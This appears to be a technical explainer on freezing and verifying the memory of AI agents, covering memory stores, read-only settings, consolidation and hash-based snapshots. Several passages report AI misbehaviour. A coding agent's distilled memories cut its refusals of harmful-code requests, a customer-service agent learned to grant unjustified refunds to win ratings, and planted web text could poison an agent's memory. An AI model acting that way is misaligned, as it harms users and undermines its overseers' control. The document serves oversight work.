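# Enforcing and verifying a learning freeze on AI agents with memory

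## What does it mean to stop an agent learning when its weights never change?

A learning freeze is a rule that nothing an AI agent experiences from a given moment on may change how it acts in later sessions. These agents run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. An agent combines a model with a loop of code, called the harness, and tools that let it read, write and act. The harness builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, and reads and writes the agent's memory. The text that the model receives at a step is its context, and a session is one run of the agent, starting from an empty context. When the session ends, the context disappears unless something saves it.

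In most of machine learning, stopping a system from learning means stopping its training. If nobody updates the weights, the system will treat a given input the same way next year as it does today. Most language-model agents run with fixed weights once deployed, because retraining takes a great deal of data and computing power. Many of them still change, because they save notes and read them in later sessions.

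AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from an industry foundation for agent software, compares several ways that current products store information outside the model's weights. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file of human-written instructions and also keeps its own notes on corrections and preferences it has encountered. Anthropic's memory tool lets the model create, update and delete files in a directory that the application controls. Mem0 and LangMem, two memory libraries, extract facts from conversations and keep them for later ones.

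*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, explains why this matters to anyone who has to vouch for an agent. An agent that resets after every task is fairly easy to reason about, because it behaves well if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls have permission. Once an agent keeps state, a procedure that worked once can run again where it no longer fits, and a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher. Inspecting the current prompt fixes neither problem. A freeze is meant to recover some of the resetting agent's simplicity while keeping what the agent has already learnt.

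### Learning outside the weights

Developers have been moving abilities out of the model for several years. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) traces the movement from weights to prompts to the harness. Its example is an agent that must add a feature to a large code base. Without outside help, the model has to keep the project's structure and conventions in a fragile prompt. With a project memory and written skill documents, it looks them up, though the model itself may be the same in both cases.

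*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that shows the full mechanism. The system's memory is a skill library, a set of folders that each hold a description, prompts and executable code. The library starts with five elementary skills, such as web search and terminal commands, and the system then repeats a five-step loop.

In the observe step, the system receives a task, and the harness adds a list of short general tips from earlier failures. In the read step, a router, which is a small separate model, picks the skill most likely to lead to success on this task. If no skill fits, the system can write a new one at this point. In the act step, the language model carries out the task with the chosen skill in its context. In the feedback step, a judge (another model call) compares the answer with the known correct answer and marks it right or wrong.

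In the last step, the write, the system recomputes the skill's utility score, which is the share of its uses that ended in a correct answer. If the answer was correct, the write ends there. If it was wrong, the system adds a tip to the list, and a model reads the record of the attempt to find the skill that contributed most to the error. Another model call rewrites that skill's files, for instance by adding a safeguard or a different strategy. If the skill has been used enough times and has failed too often, the system writes a replacement instead. It then automatically tests the changed skill on a made-up task and undoes the change if the test fails. Afterward, the agent tries the original task again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

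Switching off the write step would not fully freeze this system, because the read step can also add a skill. Each use of a skill also changes its utility score, even when nothing goes wrong, and that score later determines whether the system patches or replaces the skill.

*Memento-Skills* writes the agent's policy, the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, as

$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

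Here $M_t$ is the memory at time $t$, and $c$ is one entry in it. $\mu$ is the probability that the router picks that entry, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the language model takes action $a$ given $s$ and $c$. The language model's weights determine only $p_{\text{LLM}}$ in the formula.

Suppose the memory holds a single entry, and with that entry in its context the model takes the right action with probability 0.1. The agent then writes a second entry, with which the model takes the right action with probability 0.9, and the router selects the new entry 80% of the time. The policy's probability of taking the right action rises from 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, even though $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the same function as before.

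The measured effect can be large. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions in eight subject areas, the system practised on 788 questions and then answered 38.7% of 342 new ones correctly, against 17.9% for a baseline. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants, the figures were 66.0% and 52.3%, but that test had only 65 questions, so the gap is about nine questions. The baseline was the same loop with the rewriting and discovery of skills switched off, so the figures measure what improving the skills adds. They do not compare an agent with a memory to one without.

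Practice helped only where the new tasks resembled the old ones. *Memento-Skills* reports that on GAIA, the agent never used most of the skills it had improved in training during the test, because no test question was similar enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent's library grew to 235 skills, and it often reused a skill from one biology question on another. An agent can therefore learn a good deal that doesn't affect its performance until a similar task comes up, which makes it hard to detect learning by watching performance.

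### The four places where state sits

The situation $s$ in the formula, which includes whatever the agent finds in its environment, also changes over time. Freezing $M_t$ does not stop $s$ from changing. Determining what a freeze would have to cover requires a list of all the places where an agent's state can be stored.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes four kinds of agent state. The working context is the prompt, which contains instructions, tool descriptions, recalled memories and recent results, plus the cache of intermediate calculations that the server running the model keeps for that prompt. Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness stores outside the prompt. Persistent memory holds records that last from run to run. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files and processes for a coding agent,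 or pages and browser sessions for a web agent.

Information lasts for different lengths of time in these places. The working context should be cleared when the session ends. Session history may outlast the session, in some products by design. AAIF notes, for example, that OpenAI's Conversations API keeps conversations that an application can reopen in another session or on another device. Persistent memory is meant to last. Files in the environment also stay where the agent put them, so an agent that reads back its own files has a memory even if nobody declared one.

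Shah and Kathrotia also describe how the harness moves state between the four. When it assembles a context, it loads rule files and recalled memories. An observation brings part of the environment into the context, a memory write saves something from the context to the store, and an action changes the environment. A lesson can therefore pass from one session to the next in two ways. It can be written to the memory store and loaded into a later context, or an action can leave it in the environment for a later observation to bring back. The second path need not involve the store.

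This list may still be incomplete. Ding and colleagues count as persistent state several things that few people would call memory, including open task lists, permissions, credentials, audit records and the triggers that make an agent act unprompted. They also found that researchers have worked more on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing it or giving it up, and a freeze falls within the less studied area.

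### Why anyone would want a freeze

The usual reason to give an agent a memory is to let it learn, so a rule against learning needs a justification. One is that evaluators need repeatable results, and an agent that learns during a hundred-task evaluation is slightly different at each task.

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how memory affects the spread of an agent's scores across repeated runs. They ran two published memory methods three times each on web-browsing benchmarks, alongside the same agent without a memory. Across 24 combinations of method and task type, the spread was larger with memory in 17, smaller in five and the same in two. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with one of the methods. Three runs give only a rough idea of spread,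 but the cause is fairly clear. A lucky or unlucky early task changes what the agent writes to memory, and the difference builds up from there.

The order of the tasks mattered more. In the benchmark's usual order, the same method scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory, which could be chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it lost 4.5 points. The usual order happens to begin with easy tasks, so the agent had been learning from an unplanned curriculum.

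If the store stays fixed during the evaluation, every task runs with the same memory, and an evaluator can rerun task 60 without first rerunning the 59 before it. The model's own variation remains, as the 4.4 points show.

The other reason is that an agent's memories can make it more harmful, even when no attacker has planted anything in them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and distil strategies from them. They then tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding an instruction to treat the memories as reference material and decide independently raised refusals only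 to 66.9%.

Such a change can also come suddenly. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds with ten queries. Its behaviour held steady and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Ten queries are a small sample, but the logs make this explanation credible. The timing of a freeze therefore matters, since a freeze at round 60 would have preserved the bad lesson that a freeze at round 50 would have prevented.

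Under the EU AI Act (2024), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to "learn" after release, the Act's *Recital 128* (2024) exempts changes only if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the conformity assessment. The Act also relies on providers' monitoring after release to deal with the risks of such learning. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the high-risk obligations. The think-tank CERRE's paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as late 2027 or 2028.

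### A coding agent and a flag

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent works in one repository, the shared folder where a software team keeps its source code and the code's history. The agent's memory store has three files: `project.md` for facts about the code, `preferences.md` for the team's likes and dislikes, and `procedures.md` for the steps of recurring jobs. The agent can also comment on tickets, the entries in the team's list of bugs and requests.

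The agent fills the three files in sessions 1 to 3. The team is satisfied with the result and declares a learning freeze. The agent may still read its memory, but nothing it experiences after the freeze may change how it works in later sessions.

In session 4, somebody asks the agent to fix a bug. It makes the change, runs the tests and sees them fail. After some trial and error, it discovers that the tests pass only with the flag `--serial`, which runs them one at a time. Before the freeze, it would have added a line about this to `procedures.md`, and session 5 would have started with that line in its context.

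### Three claims about a freeze

When the team says that the freeze is holding, it could mean any of three things.

1. Unchanged store: since the freeze, nobody and nothing has written to the named memory stores.
2. Unchanged behaviour: the sessions since the freeze make no difference to how the agent behaves later, compared with the same time spent idle.
3. No carry-over: no information from a session since the freeze reaches any later session, by any route.

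Claim 1 covers only writes to named places, here the three files. If the agent changes one of these files and then changes it back, it violates the claim even though the file's contents match the original.

Claim 2 makes a comparison with idle time because other things can change between sessions. A colleague may merge new code, or the company that supplies the model may replace it with a newer version. Session 5 would then differ from session 3 even if session 4 had never happened, and that difference should not be called learning. The comparison is therefore between two hypothetical copies of the agent, one that ran session 4 and one that sat idle, both given the same task at the same later time. Because a language model's output is partly random, two runs will seldom match exactly, so the claim is that every course of action has the same probability for both copies.

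Claim 3 does not restrict the old memories, so what the agent learnt in sessions 1 to 3 may still reach session 5. It is otherwise very strict, and resembles computer scientist Butler Lampson's 1973 condition that a confined program be memoryless.

Claim 3 implies claim 2, and the proof is short. Let $E$ stand for whatever happened between the freeze and the later session, including the possibility that nothing did. In the later session the model receives a text $x_1$ and takes an action $a_1$, receives $x_2$ and takes $a_2$, and so on to step $n$. Write $h_{k-1}$ for everything in that session before step $k$. Then

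$$P(x_1, a_1, \ldots, x_n, a_n \mid E) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(x_k \mid h_{k-1}, E)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a_k \mid h_{k-1}, x_k)$$

$E$ appears only in the first factor, through the texts that the model receives. The second factor does not contain $E$ because the weights are the same whatever the agent did in between. If no information from the intervening sessions reaches this one, the texts do not depend on $E$ either, so $E$ drops out of the product and the agent acts with the same probabilities as if it had been idle.

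There are no other implications among the three. The table lists five things that might happen to the discovery about `--serial` and shows which claims stay true in each case.

| What happens to the discovery | Unchanged store | Unchanged behaviour | No carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| It disappears with the context of session 4 | true | true | true |
| The agent adds it to `procedures.md`, and session 5 reads and follows it | false | false | false |
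| The agent adds it to `procedures.md`, but a fault in the harness keeps every later session from loading the file | false | true | true |
| The agent puts the flag into the repository's test script, and session 5 uses the script to run the tests | true | false | false |
| The agent mentions it in a ticket; session 5 reads the ticket but only has to correct a spelling mistake | true | true | false |

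The test script shows that claim 1 implies neither of the other claims, because all three memory files are unchanged and session 5 still benefits from what session 4 found out. The faulty harness shows the reverse, that a store can change without any effect. This also happens in practice. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports a storage layer that wrote records which nothing ever read. As a result, all of its developers' earlier experiments comparing the system with and without memory had run without memory on both sides.

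The ticket shows how claim 2 differs from claim 3, because the information is in the agent's context but the agent has no use for it. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) estimates how often this happens, using 8,000 recorded runs in which agents with one of three memory systems tried to fix real software bugs. A language model judged what happened to each memory that reached an agent. Most of the memories were irrelevant to the task. Of the relevant ones, between 51% and 80% went unused, depending on the system. The agents' success rate with memory was within 0.4 percentage points of their rate without it.

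Despite those equal scores, some memories did change what the agents did, more often for the better than for the worse. In 23.2% of the runs where a memory helped, the agent still failed the task. An auditor who compared only success rates would have missed these effects. A language model with access to the correct solution labelled the effects, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

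Session 5 behaves as it would have after an idle week because its task is to correct a spelling mistake. If session 6 opens the same ticket and has to run the tests, it may well add the flag. A claim that behaviour is unchanged therefore holds only for some set of later tasks, and whoever makes the claim ought to specify those tasks.

All three claims allow the agent to learn within a session. Once it has discovered the `--serial` flag in session 4, it can use it for every test run in that session. The freeze permits this because the discovery is in the agent's context, which is supposed to disappear when the session ends. (A month-long session would therefore allow a month of learning.) But during the rest of session 4 the agent also edits files, runs commands and perhaps answers a ticket while it knows about `--serial`, and the results may still be there when session 5 begins.

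## How is a memory store made read-only, and who can still write to it?

Of the three claims, an unchanged store is the easiest to enforce, because the store is kept in named locations and a computer can refuse writes to them. From the weakest method to the strongest, a team can tell the agent not to write to the store, remove the tool that writes to memory, make the file system or database refuse writes, or run the agent without the store.

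### From an instruction to a detached store

An instruction not to write to memory is text in the agent's context, and the model decides at every step how to act on it. It will usually comply, but nothing blocks the write when it doesn't. The harness may also add the opposite instruction. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, enabling the tool automatically adds a prompt telling Claude to record its progress in memory because its context might be reset at any moment. If a developer adds "do not write to memory", the model then has two contradictory instructions. The developer's instruction can also be lost in a long session, since many harnesses make room by summarising older context. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set.

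Developers write many rules that only the model can apply. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) found 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files, the instruction files that Claude Code loads. Claude Code's built-in controls could fully enforce only about 4–16% of them, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match. (A reading of 50 complete files showed that the search had missed about a third of the rules, so the range describes only the ones it found.) For example, Claude Code can block a particular command, but it can't enforce a ban on committing passwords because no built-in control can read what a commit contains.

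Code can enforce a freeze rule such as "Do not edit anything in the memory folder" because the rule specifies a location. A rule such as "Do not carry over what you learn" doesn't specify a location or command, so its enforcement depends on how the model interprets it.

A developer can make Anthropic's memory tool read-only by allowing the command that views files and returning an error for the five that create, edit, insert into, delete and rename them. This is possible because the model only requests each command, and the developer's own application carries it out. Deletion has to be blocked too, since an agent that deletes a warning changes what later sessions will read. Removing the tool entirely would also close this one way of writing, but the agent could then no longer view its old memories.

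This protection fails if the agent can write to the same files another way. If the memory folder is an ordinary folder on the machine where the agent's shell runs, a one-line shell command can add text to `procedures.md` without using the memory tool.

A file system can block writes from any program, including both the shell and the memory tool. A database can block all writes from a given account. These blocks work regardless of what the model does, provided the agent can't remove them. On Linux, for example, a file's owner can normally restore its own write permission. Somebody outside the sandbox must therefore impose the restriction, using rights that the agent's processes lack.

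If the team detaches the store, the agent can't reach it, so there is no restriction to get around. But the agent also loses everything it learnt in sessions 1 to 3, which a freeze is supposed to keep. The team could paste the three files into the prompt of each new session, which works well for a small memory. Other agents and people can still change the original store, but the frozen agent no longer reads it.

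### Read-only memory in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is an Anthropic service that runs agents for developers. Each session has a sandbox, the isolated machine or container where the agent's tools run. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store as a collection of text documents that appear in the sandbox as files in a directory. The agent reads and writes them with the same tools it uses for any other file. Because there is no separate memory tool to remove, a freeze has to rely on the file system.

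When developers create a session, they can attach up to eight memory stores and set each one to `read_write` or `read_only`. The setting applies only to that store in that session, and the default is `read_write`. A freeze therefore depends on every piece of code that creates sessions, because a script that omits the setting gives its sessions write access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warned that attackers could exploit this default. Text planted in a web page could lead the agent to write malicious content into the store, and later sessions would trust that content as memory.

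Nobody can add a store to a running session or remove one from it. This makes the freeze more stable, but a session that started with write access before the freeze keeps its store afterward. The team has to end such sessions before it can accurately say the freeze has begun.

In the running example, the team keeps its three files in a store named Team Memory and creates session 4 with `read_only` access. The agent discovers the `--serial` flag and tries to add a line to `/mnt/memory/team-memory/procedures.md`. The file system rejects the write and returns an error. Writing through a shell command fails in the same way. The agent cannot create a new file elsewhere under `/mnt/memory/` either, because that directory is also read-only. The service logs each attempt with its result, so the team can see what the agent tried to save. The agent still has the lesson in its context for the rest of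 the session, and it could put the flag in the repository, which these restrictions do not cover.

A developer can also archive a store, which makes the store itself read-only. Archiving is permanent, and no new session can attach an archived store. It therefore suits a reference copy of the memory as it stood on the day of the freeze, but not an agent that should keep using what it knows. The table compares the options. The API is the interface through which a developer's programs control the service, and the Console is the service's website.

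| Measure | Can the frozen agent's new sessions read the store? | Can they write to it? | Can other agents' sessions write to it? | Can people and programs edit it through the API or Console? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_only` in the frozen agent's sessions | yes | no | yes | yes |
| `read_only` in all sessions | yes | no | no | yes |
| Store left out of the frozen agent's sessions | no | no | yes | yes |
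| Store archived | no | no | no | no |

None of these measures produces a store that new sessions can read and nobody can change. A team that wants both has to use `read_only` in all sessions and separately limit who can edit the store through the API and the Console.

### When the store is a copy

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains how developers can also run the sandbox on their own machines while Anthropic runs the rest of the agent. A program called a worker runs on the developer's machine, downloads the session's memory stores and carries out the tool calls that Claude requests. Anthropic keeps the original stores, and the sandbox holds a copy that the worker synchronises during the session.

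On such a machine, `read_only` is a weaker guarantee. Anthropic's *Security model* describes the store as "protected from upload, not from local modification". No local change reaches the original store, and the worker's own write and edit tools reject changes to the local copy. But shell commands and any custom tools the developer runs in the sandbox can still alter the copy. Later steps in the session then read the altered text until someone changes that memory in the original store.

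In session 4, the agent could therefore use its shell to add `--serial` to its local copy of `procedures.md` and read it back an hour later. The original store has not changed, and a freeze permits learning that ends with the session. The freeze fails only if the copy survives and a later session reads it. The worker normally deletes the copy when the session ends, but not if it stops without running its cleanup step. Anthropic makes developers responsible for removing leftovers and for separating sessions that share a file system.

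Anthropic recommends that developers who want to prevent even local changes disable the shell and give the agent no custom tool that can write to the sandbox's file system. This is a serious limitation for a coding agent, which needs the shell to run tests.

### The writers that remain

A read-only setting restricts only the session that has it. Other sessions with write access can still change the store, and Anthropic syncs the files across all sessions that share it. The contents of a read-only directory can therefore change while the frozen agent is working. Suppose the team has a second agent that sorts incoming tickets and can write to Team Memory. This second agent reads a comment about `--serial` that the coding agent left on a ticket and saves the tip in `procedures.md`. In its next session, the coding agent then learns from its own earlier experience, even though it never wrote to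 the store.

Team members can also edit a memory in the Console, and programs can do so through the API. Any such edit means the store is no longer unchanged, but it breaks the freeze only if it carries over something from the agent's recent sessions. A colleague who corrects an outdated server address does not break the freeze, because the correction does not come from those sessions. She does break it if she reads the log of session 4 and adds the flag by hand, because she is then passing on a lesson from that session.

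The writer's name is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record the source of every memory write along with the writer's identity. That would help where the source is text that the harness handled, but not where a colleague read the log and typed the line from their own memory.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, attaches the restriction to the agent's identity. In its AgentCore Memory service, developers divide the memory into namespaces, which work like folders. For example, each user's preferences can have their own namespace. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises giving each agent its own role with a policy that lists the namespaces it may read or write. If the agent requests any other namespace, the service denies the request. If a team gives the role no write permission, the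 agent itself cannot write to memory in any session, and the team doesn't have to change a setting each time.

AgentCore's consolidation process also changes the memory by marking outdated records as invalid. A policy on the agent's role restricts only the agent, so a team that wants a freeze has to deal with this process separately.

Some products restrict what an agent can write to by default. In the managed service of AgentScope, a framework for building agents, a running agent cannot write to shared knowledge even if the developer has selected `read_write`. An application has to save the text through a management interface that requires editing permission. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, keeps the file `instructions.md` permanently read-only for agents in its managed service. However, deploying a new version of a project can update the instructions and skills, so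 a freeze has to cover routine software releases too.

### Consolidation into a new store

Anthropic offers a form of consolidation called dreaming, currently as a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer starts a dream by choosing one existing store and between 1 and 100 past sessions. A model reads the store and the session transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries, adds new insights, and puts the result in a new store. The original store does not change. The sessions can come from different agents, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes sharing lessons across agents as one of the benefits.

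Dreaming can bring back the lesson that the file system rejected in session 4. The service keeps each session's transcript until somebody deletes it, and the one from session 4 contains the failing tests, the discovery of the flag and the line that the agent tried to save. A dream that includes session 4 can extract the lesson and write it to the new store. Developers can then attach the new store to later sessions, in place of the old one or alongside it. If they attach it to session 5, the agent starts with `--serial` in its memory. Yet the old store, Team Memory, stayed read-only and unchanged throughout, so its hash would still match.

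The lesson may also come back in a stronger form. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on how it could be used. For example, a note that a project's tests needed `--serial` on one machine could become a rule that they always need it.

A freeze must therefore fix the list of attached stores as well as their contents. For each session, the list should give every store's identifier and access setting. The identifier is needed because the service derives the directory from the store's name, so a new store called Team Memory would appear at the same path as an old one with that name. The list should also include any instructions that developers add when they attach a store, because the agent sees these directly and they can run to 4,096 characters, which is easily enough to hold a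 lesson.

Before each session starts, the team could compare this list with the one from the day of the freeze. Forbidding dreams would be a useful extra precaution, but a new store has no effect on the agent until somebody attaches it.

A dream that reads only sessions 1 to 3 carries over nothing from after the freeze, so all three claims can remain true. But the dream has rewritten the agent's memories, so the agent may behave differently once it has the new store. An evaluator who needs every task to run with the same memory would also have to rule out switching to the new store, and a fixed list of stores does so.

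### What a freeze costs

A freeze gives up whatever the agent would have learnt next. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes the Japanese company Rakuten, which reports 97% fewer first-pass errors from agents that learn from every session. This is a customer's claim in a product announcement, with no published method. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from early lessons, which a later freeze would keep, and how much came from lessons the freeze would have prevented.

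*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what happens when the facts in a memory stop being true. It ran sequences of 160 tasks in which each kind of task had a right tool, and the memory recorded which tool had worked. Partway through, the experimenters switched the right tools without telling the agent. An agent with an append-only memory, which keeps every record in use, then succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. When the tasks involved real file operations, the rates were 20.3% and 29.8%.

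Outdated preferences did more damage. When users' preferences reversed, the success rate was 13.8% with the append-only memory and 83.7% without memory. In the running example, `preferences.md` may therefore be riskier than `procedures.md`.

*TEPA* gives a simple condition under which a memory is worse than none. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, $\eta$ the probability that it then follows the entry, and $b$ the gain in success rate from entries that are still correct. The memory does net harm if

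$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

Suppose `procedures.md` names a test command that the team replaces a month after the freeze. The agent reads the old line in 90% of the sessions that run tests and follows it in half of those, so the line causes a failure in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the sessions that run tests. If the memories that are still correct raise the success rate in these sessions by less than 45 percentage points, the agent would do better with no memory.

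These figures probably overstate the danger for a capable agent. The tool and preference experiments used deterministic programs instead of a language model, and these programs repeat mistakes that a model might notice. A coding agent that sees an old command fail can look for the new one in the same session, but it will have to look again in every later session because the freeze stops it from saving the answer.

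The experiments also did not test a frozen store, since an append-only memory can still receive new records. The closest comparison is a memory that replaces an old record only after a different choice has succeeded. It also scored 21.0% on the switched tools, because the old record kept leading the agent to the wrong tool and so was not replaced. A frozen store would keep such a record even if a different choice succeeded.

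Zhou and colleagues used revocation to solve the problem. Their system counts how often experience confirms or contradicts each record. When recent evidence contradicts a record, the system takes it out of use and archives it for later inspection. With revocation, the success rate after the switch was 95.0%, and most of the remaining failures came in the first few tasks, before enough evidence had built up. A learning freeze rules out this solution, because revoking a record after recent failures is a way of learning from them.

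The team can still detach the store when the memories become too old. In the tool experiment, doing so would have raised success from 21.0% to 30.9%. The team can also have a person correct the outdated entries, as long as the corrections are not based on the agent's sessions since the freeze.

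## What do snapshots and content hashes prove?

Other agents, people and programs can still change a frozen store, so a team that claims its store hasn't changed needs a way to check. A snapshot is a complete copy of the store at one moment. The team can take one on the day the freeze begins, take another later, and compare the two.

Content hashes make the comparison quick. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any amount of data into a 64-character fingerprint, or hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and no two different inputs are known to share one. Even a tiny edit produces a very different hash. The hash of the character `1` begins with `6b86b273`, and the hash of `2` begins with `d4735e3a`.

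### From three files to one value

A program can reduce a whole memory store to one hash in five steps.

1. Export every record in the store, together with its path.
2. Put each record into a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
3. Compute the hash of each record.
4. Sort the records by path and write a list with one line for each, giving its path and its hash. This list is the manifest.
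5. Hash the manifest. The result is a single value for the whole store, the store hash.

If $r_i$ is the text of record $i$ in its fixed format, $p_i$ is its path and $H$ is SHA-256, the store hash $R$ is

$$R = H\big(p_1, H(r_1),\; p_2, H(r_2),\; \ldots,\; p_n, H(r_n)\big)$$

The manifest includes the paths because an agent may never open a file that has been renamed, even though the hash of its text stays the same. Sorting matters because the same records in a different order would give a different store hash. In Claude Managed Agents, for example, Anthropic's server decides the order of the memory list.

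In the running example, suppose `procedures.md` tells the agent to run the tests with `--workers 4`, which splits them among four processes. After the freeze, somebody changes the 4 to a 1. The tests now run one at a time, which is the lesson the agent learned in session 4, so changing a single character is enough to put that lesson in the file. The table shows the manifest before and after the edit, with invented hashes shortened to eight characters.

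| Path | Hash at the freeze | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| `/preferences.md` | `41c09e7a` | `41c09e7a` |
| `/procedures.md` | `b8d2f613` | `07ae95c4` |
| `/project.md` | `e95b3082` | `e95b3082` |
| Store hash | `5f37d1ac` | `c2684be9` |

The store hash shows only that something has changed. The manifest shows that the change is in `procedures.md`. The team needs the text of both snapshots to find the changed character, so it should keep the copies as well as the hashes.

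If another agent writes to the store during an export, the snapshot may mix old and new records and match no state the store was ever in. The team should therefore pause all writers until the export finishes.

### Choosing the fixed format

Two files can look identical on screen and still contain different bytes, for example because one program ends each line with one invisible character and another uses two. Many databases export their records as JSON, a text format that allows a record's fields to appear in any order. If an update to the export tool changes that order, every hash changes even though no memory has. The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, an internet specification, prevents this by sorting the fields and restricting how their values may be written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format called CBOR for its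 log of agent actions, because JSON's rules for numbers, field order and Unicode characters are too loose.

Those mistakes cause false alarms, but the opposite mistake is worse because it hides a change. Suppose a program joins each path to its text without a separator. A file named `a` that contains `bc` and a file named `ab` that contains `c` then both become `abc` and get the same hash. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) describe a memory system that signs every entry, and they warn that an ambiguous format would let an attacker forge two different entries with the same signature. A format that ignores capitalization or extra spaces also hides edits, which can matter in a file of commands.

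The team must also decide which fields to include in a record. Some stores update a field, such as the date of last use, every time the agent reads an entry. If the record includes that field, the record's hash will change after an ordinary session. The team can safely leave the field out only if nothing else in the system uses it. The utility scores in *Memento-Skills*, for example, belong in the record because they help determine which skills the system rewrites.

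### Checking one record among 10,000

A Managed Agents store can hold up to 10,000 memories. To check one of them against the store hash, an auditor would need the whole manifest, which lists the path and hash of every memory. A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, so the auditor needs much less data for this check.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give a standard definition, which they use for public logs of website certificates. A program hashes each record to get a leaf. It then joins neighbouring hashes two by two and hashes each pair, does the same with the results, and continues until only one value remains. This value, the root, takes the place of the store hash. For the three files in the example, sorted by path, the calculation is

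$$L_i = H(0, d_i), \qquad \text{root} = H\big(1,\; H(1, L_1, L_2),\; L_3\big)$$

where $d_i$ is record $i$ with its path. The 0 marks a leaf and the 1 marks a combination of two hashes. Without these marks, someone could present two joined hashes as if they were a record, and the root would still match.

To check `procedures.md`, the auditor hashes the file to get $L_2$, combines it with $L_1$, combines the result with $L_3$, and compares the outcome with the root. The team has to supply only $L_1$ and $L_3$, and the auditor never sees the other two files.

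Each additional hash in such a proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold, from 8,192 with 13 hashes to 16,384 with 14. For a store of 10,000 memories, the auditor therefore needs at most 14 hashes from the team, or 448 bytes.

A Merkle inclusion proof shows that one memory belongs to the frozen store. It can't show that nobody has added another memory, so the auditor has to compare the tree's roots to check that. A team with three files doesn't need a tree, because its manifest is only three lines long.

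### What the snapshot must include besides memory

A hash of the memory files covers only those files, but the agent's behaviour also depends on everything else the harness gives the model. The manifest should therefore have entries for those inputs too.

| Part | What to include in the manifest | A change that the memory files would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Hash of every file in each skill's folder, including code | Someone rewrites a script and leaves its description alone |
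| System prompt | Hash of the complete standing instructions | Someone adds "run the tests one at a time" |
| Tool list | Each tool's name, description and input format, and a hash of its code | Someone adds a tip to a tool's description |
| Attached stores | Each store's identifier, access setting, description and instructions | Someone attaches a second store that holds the lesson |
| Model | Exact identifier and settings | The team moves to a newer model |

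Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise include hashes of the agent program, its tools and its skills in the record of each action. Some of these parts overlap. In Managed Agents, for example, each attached store's description becomes part of the system prompt. A coworker could write "the tests here need `--serial`" into the description of Team Memory, and the agent would see it in the next session even though none of the three files had changed.

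Some prompts also contain the date or the user's name. The team can hash the fixed part of the prompt and list the variable parts separately, so that a new date or user does not change the hash.

The model identifier is weaker evidence than the other entries because it is only a name, which can stay the same when the model changes. A team that runs the model on its own machines can hash the weights file, but a team that uses a provider's API has to trust the provider to keep the same model under the same name. An identifier that always points to the newest version is useless for showing that the model hasn't changed.

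### Vector stores

Some agents keep their memories in a vector store, which finds entries by meaning instead of by path. A small model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The store then builds an index, which lets it find similar embeddings without comparing them all. A team should hash the records, meaning the texts and their labels, but not the index.

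Two stores with the same records can have different indexes. *d-HNSW* (2026) explains that HNSW, a common type of index, arranges embeddings in layers and assigns each new one a random top layer. If the team rebuilds such an index after a server upgrade, its hash will probably change even though every memory is the same.

The embeddings can also differ between machines, as a small experiment in *Valori* (Gudur, 2025) shows. Gudur ran the same code and embedding model on a Windows PC and a MacBook, then compared the first five numbers in the embedding of one sentence. All five differed, the first by about 0.00000003. Gudur warns that such differences could change which memories a search returns. That may be rare, since the embeddings were almost identical, but any difference changes a hash.

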